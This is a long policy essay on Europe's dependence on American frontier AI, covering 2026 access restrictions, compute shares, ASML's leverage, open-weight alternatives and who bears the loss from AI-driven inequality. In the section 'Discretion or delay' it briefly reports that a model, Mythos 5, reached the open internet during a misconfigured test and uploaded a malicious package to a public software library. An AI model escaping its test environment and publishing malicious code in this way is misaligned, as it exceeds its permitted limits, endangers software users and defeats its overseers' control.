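By December the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had reached much the same conclusion as Mensch. She said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe should invest where dependence was riskiest, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Grouping the two countries is a little unfair to the United States, whose main restriction on a model in general use had lasted less than three weeks. But von der Leyen was deciding where to invest for the next decade, and for that purpose America's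 ability to restrict access mattered more than how briefly it had first done so.

### Aimed at foreigners, or at everyone?

The restrictions look rather different once those that singled out foreigners are separated from those that also held Americans back.

| Restriction | Who faced it | Effect on Americans | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule | Chip buyers in most countries, including 17 EU members | Limits on building data centres abroad | Withdrawn before most of it applied |
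| Mythos Preview | Everyone outside a chosen group | Most had no access, but the first partners were American | Two months until a safer model went on sale |
| Executive order | Everyone except federal agencies and chosen partners | The same wait, unless chosen | Up to 30 days per model |
| Fable 5 order | Foreign nationals | Lost access too | 18 days |
| Return of Mythos 5 | Partners without US approval | Some American organisations came first | Until September for ENISA |
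| Astra | Everyone outside the first group | The same stages | Days for general use |

Only the Diffusion Rule sorted allies into better and worse groups on purpose. The Fable 5 order named foreigners but affected everyone. In the two Mythos cases, Americans had priority for a product that very few people could get. None of the restrictions punished a European government, and none came with a demand for concessions, unlike the ultimatum over ASML in *Europe 2031*.

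### Discretion or delay

Leicht concludes from the events of 2026 that allies' access to American frontier AI increasingly depends on American discretion. On June 12 the US government cut off every customer in Europe within hours. Its letter to Anthropic gave no detailed reasons, and no allied government had a right to hear them or to appeal. The controls ended when an American company satisfied an American department. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Europeans influenced the decision to impose the controls or the decision to lift them.

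These restrictions can also be interpreted less pessimistically, because the waits were short and the models could do harm. In September Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had reached the open internet during a badly configured test and uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, which makes the security concerns harder to dismiss as an excuse. AISI also tested models early. Unlike the fictional companies in *Europe 2031*, Anthropic wanted its foreign customers back. It protested against the order, worked to reverse it and resumed worldwide sales the day after it ended.

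Both readings can be right, since one is about who holds the power and the other about how they have used it so far. The optimists have the better evidence on how it has been used, because a government that wanted to keep AI's economic benefits at home would hardly have let Anthropic sell Fable 5.2 abroad at a lower price than its predecessor.

The suspension was also a poor test of how much a cutoff would hurt. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few firms could have come to depend on it, and its users still had Anthropic's older models and other companies' models. Cheap alternatives were also spreading. García-Herrero reports that American models handled about 30 percent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, down from around 70 percent a year earlier. She adds that American companies still dominate the expensive end of the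 market.

Europeans also had some accidental protection in June. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so American businesses lost access too and had a reason to want the order lifted. Europeans may not have that protection again. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to establish their users' nationality. With such checks, a company could obey the same order by cutting off only foreigners, and its American customers might hardly notice.

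## How dependent Europe is, and what others need from it

The harm from such a cutoff would depend on what Europeans could use instead, and the US government's willingness to order one would depend partly on what they could withhold in return. Europe has about a twentieth of the world's AI compute and buys most of its cloud services from American companies. But anyone can download Chinese models that trail the American ones by a few months, and the chip industry needs machines that only one Dutch firm makes.

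### Counting chips

Juijn and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI compute at about 80 percent in June 2026. Other common figures are 75 and 72 percent. The estimates differ mainly because they count different things.

The 75 percent figure comes from Epoch AI, a research institute, and describes the performance in May 2025 of clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. It is based on a database of 500 AI supercomputers, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) introduced. The database is a large sample, but it leaves out systems that their owners don't disclose. Segal uses the same figure in *The AI Balance of Power*.

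The 72 percent figure is newer and comes from customs records. It is the share of AI compute since 2022 that has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. About 10 percent has ended up in China, which leaves 18 percent for everyone else. Europe shares that 18 percent with Japan, India and the Gulf states, so a European share of about 5 percent of the total is plausible on either count.

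Europe's share used to be larger. In December 2020, the EU alone had about 11 percent of AI-related computing capacity, according to data in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026).

| What is counted | Date | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related computing capacity | December 2020 | 41% | 36% | 11% (EU only) |
| Known GPU clusters | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | not given |
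| Where AI compute ended up | 2022 to October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | not given |
| All AI compute | 2026 | about 80% | 5 to 11% | about 5% |

The last row gives a range for China because its share depends on how compute is measured. Europe 2031 puts that share at about 11 percent measured by electricity use, but only about 5 percent in H100-equivalents, which express computing power as a number of Nvidia's H100 chips. The figures differ because Chinese chips do less work per watt. The choice of unit hardly affects Europe's share, because Europeans use the same chips as Americans.

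Europe should have about 2 gigawatts of AI data centres by the end of 2026. The world had about 30 gigawatts at the start of the year, and Europe 2031 puts current growth at about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, the world would have about 66 gigawatts by the end of the year, and Europe's share would be about 3 percent. The 5 percent figure may be slightly too high, although the European count leaves out ordinary data centres that do some AI work.

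*Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, counted about 123,000 H100-equivalents operating in Europe at the start of 2026, against roughly 1.4 million in the United States. Both totals must be far too low, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's capacity at 17.1 million, so the ratio of about one to eleven is more useful. Counting confirmed and likely projects, the RAND study projects 3.2 million in Europe and at least 19.4 million in the United States by 2030, or about one to six. Because the American figure is a minimum, Europe may close less of the gap than that ratio suggests, and Europe 2031 forecasts a ratio closer to one to thirteen in 2031.

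All these figures are based on where the chips are, so a Microsoft data centre in Ireland counts towards Europe's 5 percent even though Microsoft has to obey American export law. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

### Money, cloud services and models

American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to Segal. European companies got only 6 percent of the world's venture capital for AI startups in 2023, according to *AI Preparedness*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in March 2026, while Mistral's 2025 round brought in €1.7 billion, most of it from ASML.

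Part of the explanation is where Europeans keep their savings. CFG reports that EU pension funds had assets worth about 32 percent of the EU's annual output in 2022, and that they put 0.018 percent of those assets into venture capital. American pension funds had assets worth 142 percent of American output and put 1.9 percent of them into venture capital. Relative to the size of each economy, American funds put in nearly 470 times as much. About 30 percent of Europe's unicorns (startups worth over $1 billion) moved abroad between 2008 and 2021, mostly to the United States.

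Chinese firms have built good models with much less money than American ones. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, by Epoch AI's estimate. Europe has less money for AI than the United States and produces fewer models than China. In 2024 American organisations produced 40 notable models, Chinese ones 15 and European ones 3. European companies hold only about 15 percent of Europe's cloud market. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70 percent, according to a 2025 estimate by the market analysts Synergy Research Group.

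Mistral is Europe's best hope of an alternative to American AI. In October 2026 it released Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, and published the weights at the end of the month. Mistral advertises that it trained the model in Europe. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that the company is pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI.

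AI models are usually compared on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a testing firm. It combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, mostly in English. Mistral's Large 4 scored 38 on version 4.3.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, making it the highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China. But at least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher, led by Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro with 46. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 58 on version 4.3 in September. Large 4 cost $1.13 per task at list price, while Xiaomi's model cost $0.13.

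Mistral does better at computer security. Its Large 4 model got 82 percent on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, slightly more than Xiaomi's model, although it trailed on two other security tests. It scored 50 on the three tests combined, compared with 33 for GPT-6 Astra and 29 for Claude Opus 5.5. The American models lost points because they declined some of the tasks. A European security team without special approval might therefore get more help from Mistral than from a much more capable American model. But that team still can't use the best American tools. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved customers, and the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports.

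### The machines that only ASML makes

Chipmakers print circuits on silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths let them print finer lines. Older machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The makers of the most advanced AI chips rely on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use 13.5 nanometres.

This light is very hard to produce. Inside the machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second and turns each into a plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with extremely smooth mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. ASML spent decades developing the technology, and Nikon and Canon, its Japanese rivals in older machines, never brought an EUV machine to market. Money alone has not produced a new competitor, because such a firm would have to match ASML and also find or replace ASML's specialised suppliers.

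This gives the Dutch, and through them Europe, leverage over the growth of AI. Europe 2031 projects that around 700 EUV machines will be in use by 2031. If half of their capacity went to AI, they could produce chips for 390 to 430 gigawatts of compute between 2026 and 2031. That is only a little more than is forecast to be needed, so a long interruption in deliveries would slow everyone down.

But some of the suppliers are American. ASML's light sources come from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, so Washington could block their export and leave ASML unable to finish a machine for any customer. Because the machines contain American technology, Washington can also invoke the Foreign Direct Product Rule, as it does against the Dutch in *Europe 2031*. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, largely because of American pressure. So far, the United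 States has steered ASML's exports more successfully than Europe has used them as leverage.

If ASML stopped supplying new machines, those already in factories would also keep running. It had delivered roughly 300 by the end of 2025. Chipmakers would lose the 400 or so more that Europe 2031 expects them to add. ASML could do faster damage by withholding spare parts and engineers, since the machines need constant maintenance.

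It would also be hard for the Dutch to hurt only the United States by withholding chipmaking machines. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips in AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI. Withholding machines only from factories in Arizona would have little effect on the American supply of chips as long as TSMC kept producing them in Taiwan. To do serious harm, the Dutch would have to cut off Taiwan, and perhaps South Korea, both of which Europe would want as partners. European companies would then run short of chips as well.

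Finally, Europe's leverage comes from one company, ASML, in one country. The Dutch government issues the export licences, so the United States needs to persuade only that government, as in the ultimatum that ends *Europe 2031*. CFG wants the EU to map its dependencies in the chip industry and coordinate its response, which would at least make it harder to single out the Dutch. The threat to withhold ASML's machines is still worth having, because replacing the company would take years. It works best as a deterrent against drastic action, since carrying it out would hurt Europe nearly as much as its target.

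### A large market with a new regulator

The EU produces roughly a sixth of the world's output. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has also been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order a provider to restrict a model or to withdraw or recall it from the European market.

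*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. The maximum fine on a company of that size would be about $2 billion, which Anthropic would notice but could pay. Withdrawing a model would be a much heavier penalty, but it would cut Europeans off from that model, which is what they fear the United States might do.

These powers work well against a company that wants European customers and is cutting corners to get them. They may have had an effect even before anyone used them, since OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic all signed the EU's code of practice for large models. They would do little if an American president told the companies to stop selling to Europe, because the Commission could fine them for past conduct but couldn't make them resume sales.

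Foreign distrust might restrain a president more than fines would. Segal warns that if American officials politicise their relationship with AI companies, foreign partners may come to mistrust American technology and adopt it more slowly. European governments don't have to organise this response, because each bank or manufacturer that decides a supplier is too risky can choose another, provided a good enough one exists.

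### How far behind the free models are

At present there are several, which is the strongest single fact against the prediction that Europeans will be shut out. The engineer Sebastian Raschka measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each important open-weight model, he counted the days from when a closed model on general sale first reached the same score to when the open model's weights were published. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary, gives most of the delays as two to six months. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model from the autumn of 2026, was only 64 days behind.

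Others get similar results. Epoch AI put the lag at about four months in May 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb's personal web page tracking 324 open models, shows the lag shrinking from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. Open models are also good enough for commercial use. Cloutier and colleagues wrote in August that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth, whereas hardly anyone had used the earlier DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work.

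Prices have fallen too. GLM-5.3 scored 45 on the Intelligence Index at $2.01 per task, and Xiaomi's newer model scored 46 at about a fifteenth of that price. If a European firm had lost its American supplier in late 2026 and was willing to use a Chinese model, it could have switched to one that was a few months older and possibly cheaper.

The measured gap depends on the test, though. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) placed the best open-weight models 6 points behind the leader in April 2026. On October 27 the firm replaced several of its tests, and the gap widened from 3 points to 12 even though no model had changed. Most of the new index relies on private questions or answers. Developers may have trained their models on material resembling the old public tests, or open-weight models may be worse at the new tasks. Either would mean that public tests somewhat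 understate the lag.

A constant lag can also become more harmful over time, as it does for the fictional developer Helios in *Europe 2031*. This could happen if the length of task that the best model can finish doubles at regular intervals and everyone else gets an equally good model four months later.

| Doubling time at the frontier | Task length others can handle, as a share of the best |
|---|---|
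| 12 months | 79% |
| 4 months | 50% |
| 2 months | 25% |
| 1 month | 6% |

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the American model speeds up research by a factor of 200. At that speed, a four-month lag would equal about 67 years of research at the ordinary pace. The optimistic evidence all comes from a period when progress was fast but far slower than that, so it applies much better to Europe in 2026 than to a world with superintelligence.

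The free models could also stop coming. Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang says developers should make the most advanced capabilities as widely available as possible, but giving models away is expensive for firms that earn so little. These firms may also lack the chips to keep up. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Governments might forbid publication for safety reasons, as they do in *Europe 2031* and in one of the Brussels scenarios. Europeans would keep the models they had already downloaded, but those would become outdated.

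Running a model still takes hardware, even if its weights are free. Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up 1,050 gigabytes, and an H100 chip holds 80, so the model needs at least 14 H100s to run. Kimi K3 would need 35. A large hospital could afford to buy or rent that many. A continent whose whole economy relied on AI agents would need millions of chips, and Europe's 5 percent would then be a serious limit.

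### Building at home or hosting Americans

On June 3, 2026, the European Commission proposed a package of laws and strategies to make Europe less dependent. The Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) lists a second Chips Act, a Cloud and AI Development Act, a strategy for open-source software and a plan for AI in the energy sector. Parliament and the member states have to approve the two acts. Parliament debated the package on June 16, according to AK Europa.

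Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that the Commission's figures are mostly targets for money it hopes to attract: €120 billion for chips, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, and €100 billion for cloud services, AI and "gigafactories", the Commission's term for its largest planned AI data centres. Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026) describes a plan to cap permitting for chip projects at 12 months, which might matter as much as the money.

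The Commission's main target for data centres is to triple Europe's capacity in five to seven years, according to Computer Weekly. That is small compared with the growth in the world's AI capacity that Europe 2031 forecasts, which is about twelvefold by 2031. If European AI capacity only tripled in that time, its share would fall from 5 percent to little more than 1 percent. But the target covers every kind of data centre, so AI capacity could grow faster than the total. If it did, most of the growth would come from private companies, which already plan much more than a tripling.

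Public computing centres are too small to change this. The EU is setting up 19 "AI factories" with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each, and plans five gigafactories four times that size (Sieker 2025, *Built for Purpose?*). Together they would have at most 975,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 6 percent of the world capacity in Stanford HAI's count. World capacity has more than tripled every year since 2022. At that rate, the same machines would make up less than 2 percent a year later.

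Andersson Lipcsey and Negele suggest that Europe could get more out of what it has through distributed training, which lets data centres in different places work together as one. Several small sites can get electricity sooner than a single enormous one, and giving more countries a share of the project makes it easier to agree on. But distributed training doesn't add any chips. The 123,000 H100-equivalents they counted across Europe are fewer than the 200,000 chips that xAI's Colossus, a single American supercomputer, was using in March 2025.

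The rival strategy accepts American models, invites American companies to build data centres in Europe and concentrates on using AI quickly. Segal describes the hope behind it, that spreading AI through an economy will matter as much as inventing it. This strategy would probably do more for European incomes over the next few years than a home-grown model 20 points behind the leader. But hosting data centres gives Europe less leverage over American companies than it may seem to, because they can build in many other places. The Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil have announced sites totalling almost 24 gigawatts, more than the 21 Europe expects by 2031.

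In practice the two strategies overlap. The Commission's procurement rules would require full European control only for the most sensitive uses, such as defence and critical infrastructure. The Belfer Center's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026) puts these at only 1 percent of public-sector data. TechRadar reports that CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, fears the Commission's package still has loopholes for large American companies. Leaving room for American companies may be an advantage for anyone worried about Europe falling behind, since most public offices could keep using the best tools.

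Based on the numbers, Europe would do better to buy American AI for ordinary work and keep enough European-owned chips to run an open-weight model in hospitals, power grids and tax offices if the Americans cut off access. This is much cheaper than competing at the frontier, and it would have made the suspension of June 2026 only a nuisance, even for a country that relied on Fable 5. Governments would have to test the open-weight model regularly and replace it every few months. They would also have to buy the chips in advance, because every other customer would be trying to buy them in the same week after a cutoff.

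## Who would bear the loss: Europeans, Americans or poorer countries

Writers disagree about who would lose most if the United States built superintelligence that did what its makers wanted. Leicht thinks it would be people outside the United States. Others expect the losers to be everyone who doesn't control the AI, including most Americans. Some expect them to be people in poor countries, and some expect nobody to lose. Europeans might not be the main losers, because some of the protections open to them wouldn't help others. European-owned chips and an open-weight model could keep a French hospital running if Europe lost access to American AI, but they wouldn't help an American clerk who lost a job to AI, and Malawi could hardly afford them.

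### Where the protections stop

Leicht counts 193 countries that have no frontier AI developer to tax or regulate. AI can harm them even if they never use it. A Polish manufacturer loses orders when a foreign competitor uses AI to cut its prices, and a criminal with a good model can rob a bank in any country. Leicht thinks these countries have more to fear if AI succeeds, because the votes, tax revenue and large labour market that would reduce such harm are American.

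Europe has weaker versions of most of these protections. Its voters can demand unemployment benefits, and a Pole can take a job in Sweden, though language is a bigger obstacle than for an American moving to Ohio. The German government can tax a machine maker whose profits have doubled because of AI. But no European election can slow down an American developer or redistribute the profits it makes in the United States. That would matter much less if customers kept nearly all the benefit, as Nordhaus estimated they did with earlier innovations. Leicht's argument depends on developers keeping a much larger share.

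He expects the periphery to progress more slowly, not to fall into misery, and thinks this sounds acceptable only because we fail to imagine how extraordinary life at the centre might become. He compares the periphery to an 18th-century society that keeps improving its sailing ships but does not industrialise. The society is no poorer than before, and its people feel wise when they hear about the destitute in Manchester. They feel less wise when they see steamships or learn that some of them are dying of infections that foreigners can already cure.

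Leicht mainly warns against self-sufficiency. A government might start by requiring public offices to buy domestic AI, then discourage private firms from buying foreign AI. Firms with worse AI have higher costs, so they need protection from imports too, as do the firms that buy from them. If a carmaker pays 10 percent more than its foreign rivals for parts, software and design, its cars will cost about 10 percent more to make.

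Taiwan and South Korea protected their industries for a while and then opened up successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world. A European country would be protecting itself from an economy growing faster than its own. If the two economies started at the same size, and the outside one grew by 10 percent a year and the protected one by 3, the outside economy would be 7 percent larger after one year and 93 percent larger after ten, so opening up would be more painful the longer the country waited.

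This is a persuasive argument against walling off a whole economy, but hardly anyone in Brussels proposes that. The Commission's plan would require full European control only for the most sensitive public uses, and that much inefficiency is worth accepting as insurance. Leicht proposes that Europe host data centres in return for access, make it easier to change jobs, and specialise in things an AI economy can't do without, such as memory chips or factories that can build robots. He admits that this means accepting "deeply entrenched technological dependence" and a degree of geopolitical submission, so his remedy for falling behind would make Europe more dependent, at least at first.

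### Americans who own nothing

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) divide people by whether they control AI. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because ordinary people bring in money and can threaten those in power. A state that taxes wages has a reason to build schools. If AI did the work, the state could fund itself by taxing AI companies, and educating its citizens would bring it no return.

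Drago and Laine compare this future to rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to only 109, while the president's circle kept the oil money. Oman's rulers were more generous partly because they feared a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such fear would restrain a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones.

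Norway did much better. It saved its oil money in a fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and Drago and Laine cite research showing that countries with fairly strong democracies generally avoided the political damage that oil did elsewhere. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the resource curse. This should reassure Americans and Europeans somewhat, but oil provides only about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue. The government still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes, and no country has tested whether democracy can survive without that need.

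Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how voters might lose influence even while elections continue. States have always needed people to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and write and apply the law. A president who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, but he wouldn't have that worry with robots that reliably obeyed him. In this respect aligned AI may be more dangerous to citizens than AI that sometimes disobeys. Legislators might also rely on AI to draft laws so complicated that voters, and eventually the legislators themselves, could no longer judge them.

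There are good reasons to think voters would do better than this. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes things worse and omit the corrective kind. People organise, strike and form parties, and they may do so long before AI displaces them, because they expect it to. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings as an incentive to work hard. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* accepts that cheap AI labour removes a force for good government, but expects existing democracies to continue at least for a while. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse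 of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

The right to vote would therefore probably protect people in the first years after automation, while courts and officials still followed their old habits, but it would be less likely to protect them later. Voters would be wise to use those early years to acquire a share of the capital, because a later government could cancel a monthly payment more easily than it could confiscate property from most of the population.

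According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent owned no stocks in 2022. A German with a large holding in American AI companies might do better than a Texan with none. But Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, imagines the American state taking the AI companies from their shareholders overnight, while the AIs carry on with the same work. An American government would probably find it easier to take shares from foreigners than from its own voters.

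Leicht's argument and the intelligence curse are therefore compatible. If American votes stopped mattering, Americans without shares would be in much the same position as Europeans without shares had been from the start. Europeans would also lose the indirect protection that American elections and courts give them now.

### Countries that have not caught up

People in poor countries have less to fall back on than Europeans or Americans. Since 2000, poor countries as a whole have been catching up with rich ones, and the Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* warns that AI could reverse this.

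Trammell and Patel explain that a poor country has many workers and few machines, so each machine it imports makes its workers much more productive. If robots did all the work, an extra machine would add about as much output in Ohio as in Uganda, and people's incomes would depend on how many machines they owned. The ratio between two countries' incomes per person would then stay roughly where it was when automation arrived.

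A country with a twentieth of American income per person would take about 154 years to catch up if it grew by 4 percent a year and the United States grew by 2, but its people would see steady progress. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would stop such countries from catching up. Few could rely on minerals instead, since natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income and foreigners own many of those in the developing world.

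Germany, which already has plenty of capital, would do much better under the same rule. It could roughly keep its present position if it got the technology at the same time as the United States and investors in both countries earned the same returns. The second condition may be hard to meet, because once factories no longer need skilled workers, their owners can build new ones anywhere. Trammell and Patel calculate that if investors earn 5 percent a year and invest all of those returns in the country with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much capital as the other after about a decade. If they earn 100 percent, it will take no more than a year. So Germany's factories are a less secure tax base than they look, and governments would have to agree on taxes to stop capital from moving away.

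How soon a country gets the technology also matters more when growth is fast. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that a fully automated economy would eventually grow by about 18 percent a year. At that rate, a country ten years behind the leader would have 19 percent of the leader's income. If both grew by 2 percent a year, it would have 82 percent. The post also notes that the latest AI models reach poor countries quickly. If that continued, the delay would be short.

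AI might help poor countries first. In the Heckscher-Ohlin model, which *What will AI do to global inequality* applies to AI, countries export whatever uses the resources they have most of. Bangladesh has many workers, so it exports clothes. If robots could sew, Bangladesh would lose its main export. But if AI replaced accountants and programmers, it would lower the price of what rich countries sell, and Bangladeshis could buy it for less. So far AI has been much better at office work than at sewing.

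Poor countries probably stand to lose the most in human terms. Europeans have more wealth to lose, but a family that misses out on growth loses more if the money would have paid for clean water than if it would have paid for a bigger flat. Leicht agrees that poor countries have a harder task in many ways, and adds that they usually have no strategic assets to waste. Europe has ASML, rich savers and skilled engineers, but these protect it only if Washington takes them into account. In *Europe 2031*, France and Germany end up in the same access tier as many far poorer countries.

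### Enough for everyone

Perhaps nobody has to lose. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Scott Alexander argues, half-jokingly, that even if a few AI owners ended up with everything, "you'll be fine". Amodei has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, so Alexander's worst case is that you own a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

The arithmetic supports him surprisingly well. If American output rose 600-fold, as in the example from growth theory, 1 percent of it would equal one and a half times today's world output. The United States has usually given about 0.2 percent of its income in foreign aid, and the same share would then come to 30 percent of today's world output every year.

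But rich countries can already afford to help the poorest people far more than they do. In 2024 nearly three quarters of people in the Democratic Republic of Congo lived on less than $2.15 a day, according to World Bank figures that Drago and Laine quote. Norway, one of the world's most generous donors, gives away about 1 percent of its income and keeps its oil fund for Norwegians. So the low cost of helping makes help more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

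Generosity could not make everything plentiful either. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that necessities become unaffordable even as total output soars. Rich foreigners could price people out in the same way. If American incomes rose elevenfold and Portuguese incomes only doubled, a Portuguese family could afford more of nearly everything, but Americans would outbid it for flats by the sea in Lisbon.

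### Is it bad to fall behind?

If those flats were the only problem, many Portuguese families would accept a doubled income. It is hard to show that the gap itself harms them. If the gap were bad in itself, destroying the Americans' gains would be an improvement in one respect, even though no Portuguese family would gain anything. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, and it suggests that a gap is bad because of its effects.

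*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, responds to an epilogue in which people's wealth before AGI turns into permanent ownership of distant galaxies, leaving an underclass that is rich by today's standards. The post points out that poor people in rich countries still die of poverty, though from rationed medicine and homelessness rather than famine. If more resources could buy a longer life, people with a thousandth as much as others might die far sooner than they needed to. Fear of permanent exclusion could also make people reckless now, since each would want to own as much as possible before ownership became fixed.

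A gap would also give the stronger side power over the weaker. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody can interfere in your choices at will. On the more familiar view, you are free as long as nobody does interfere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with slaves whose master is generally well-meaning and mostly leaves them alone. On the familiar view they have a good deal of freedom, which many people find absurd because the master could start whipping them tomorrow. Pettit would say they are unfree however kind he is, because they live as they like only with his permission.

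Pettit extends this to peoples, who he says should not have to live at the mercy of another state or a multinational company. On the familiar view of freedom, European customers lost some freedom when the Fable 5 suspension began and got it back when it ended. On Pettit's view, Washington's power over them limited their freedom both before and after the order, and the order only made that power visible. Europeans in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* are in a similar position, but permanently and in much greater comfort.

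People can depend on a supplier without being dominated by it. A baker who refuses to serve you has little power over you if there is another bakery across the street. Similarly, control over access to American AI gives the United States limited power over Europeans as long as they can switch to an open-weight model a few months behind. That control would become domination if the alternatives disappeared or fell too far behind to be useful.

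Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go can reply that unused power hurts nobody, and that the risk of its use is one more possible harm to weigh against the benefits. Suppose every doubling of income adds the same amount to a country's welfare. If the country relies on American AI, its income rises eightfold, which is three doublings, but there is some chance a cutoff will eventually leave it with half of what it has today. If it stays independent, its income only doubles. On these figures, dependence is the better choice if the chance of a cutoff is below 50 percent.

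This reply is strong, because a free country with bad hospitals is not obviously better for its citizens than a dependent one with excellent hospitals. But the calculation needs a probability that depends on what another country's leaders decide. It could be 5 percent under one president and 60 percent under the next, and by then the dependent country might be unable to reverse its choice. Even people who don't value independence for its own sake therefore have reason to pay something for a way out.

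Pettit wants states to be free from control by others, but also to be controlled by their own citizens, so his ideal also doesn't excuse European governments that mistreat their citizens. If a European superintelligence made a European government independent of its taxpayers, it would free that government from Washington but expose Europeans to the intelligence curse at home.

### Sharing the profits

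The best-known plan for spreading the gains from AI is the windfall clause, in which an AI company promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous, usually measured against world output. Promising early costs the company little, because it will probably never earn that much.

Suppose a company signed a windfall clause promising to give away half of its profits above 1 percent of world output. If its profits reached 10 percent, it would give away 4.5 percent of world output. At today's average output of roughly $14,000 per person, that is about $630 a year for everyone alive. This would nearly double the income of someone living on $2.15 a day, but add only about 1 percent to output per head in Germany. A windfall clause could greatly reduce poverty while hardly changing Europe's position relative to the United States.

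Sharing the windfall would not reduce dependence either. If the American government forbade a company to serve European hospitals, the hospitals couldn't use their share to buy the model. The payments could also be withheld, so recipients would need a court that could make the company pay and a government that would let it.

Companies can also abandon plans to share a windfall before it arrives. OpenAI originally capped its investors' profits and intended any surplus for the world at large. By April 2025, Drago and Laine wrote, it was changing its structure to remove the caps.

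Property would be harder to take away than a promise of payment. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* proposes giving everyone a share of the resources in space and barring them from selling, pledging or leasing it for a thousand years. The restriction is meant to avoid a repeat of Russia's privatisation after communism, when ordinary people got shares in state companies, mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control. The same rule could apply to shares in AI companies. Europeans would then have a permanent income, but they would still need American courts to defend it, and owning shares would not give them the right to use the companies' AI.

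### Does anyone else need strong middle powers?

Europeans have an obvious interest in keeping some power of their own. Davidson, who admits that living in Britain makes him biased, asks in his Forethought post whether this would be good for the world too. He first argues that if the United States dominated everyone and its political system then failed, the failure would be global. He thinks many middle-power democracies look more robust than the American one. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also argues against letting any single country dominate, since even a democracy might turn autocratic once it no longer needed its people's labour.

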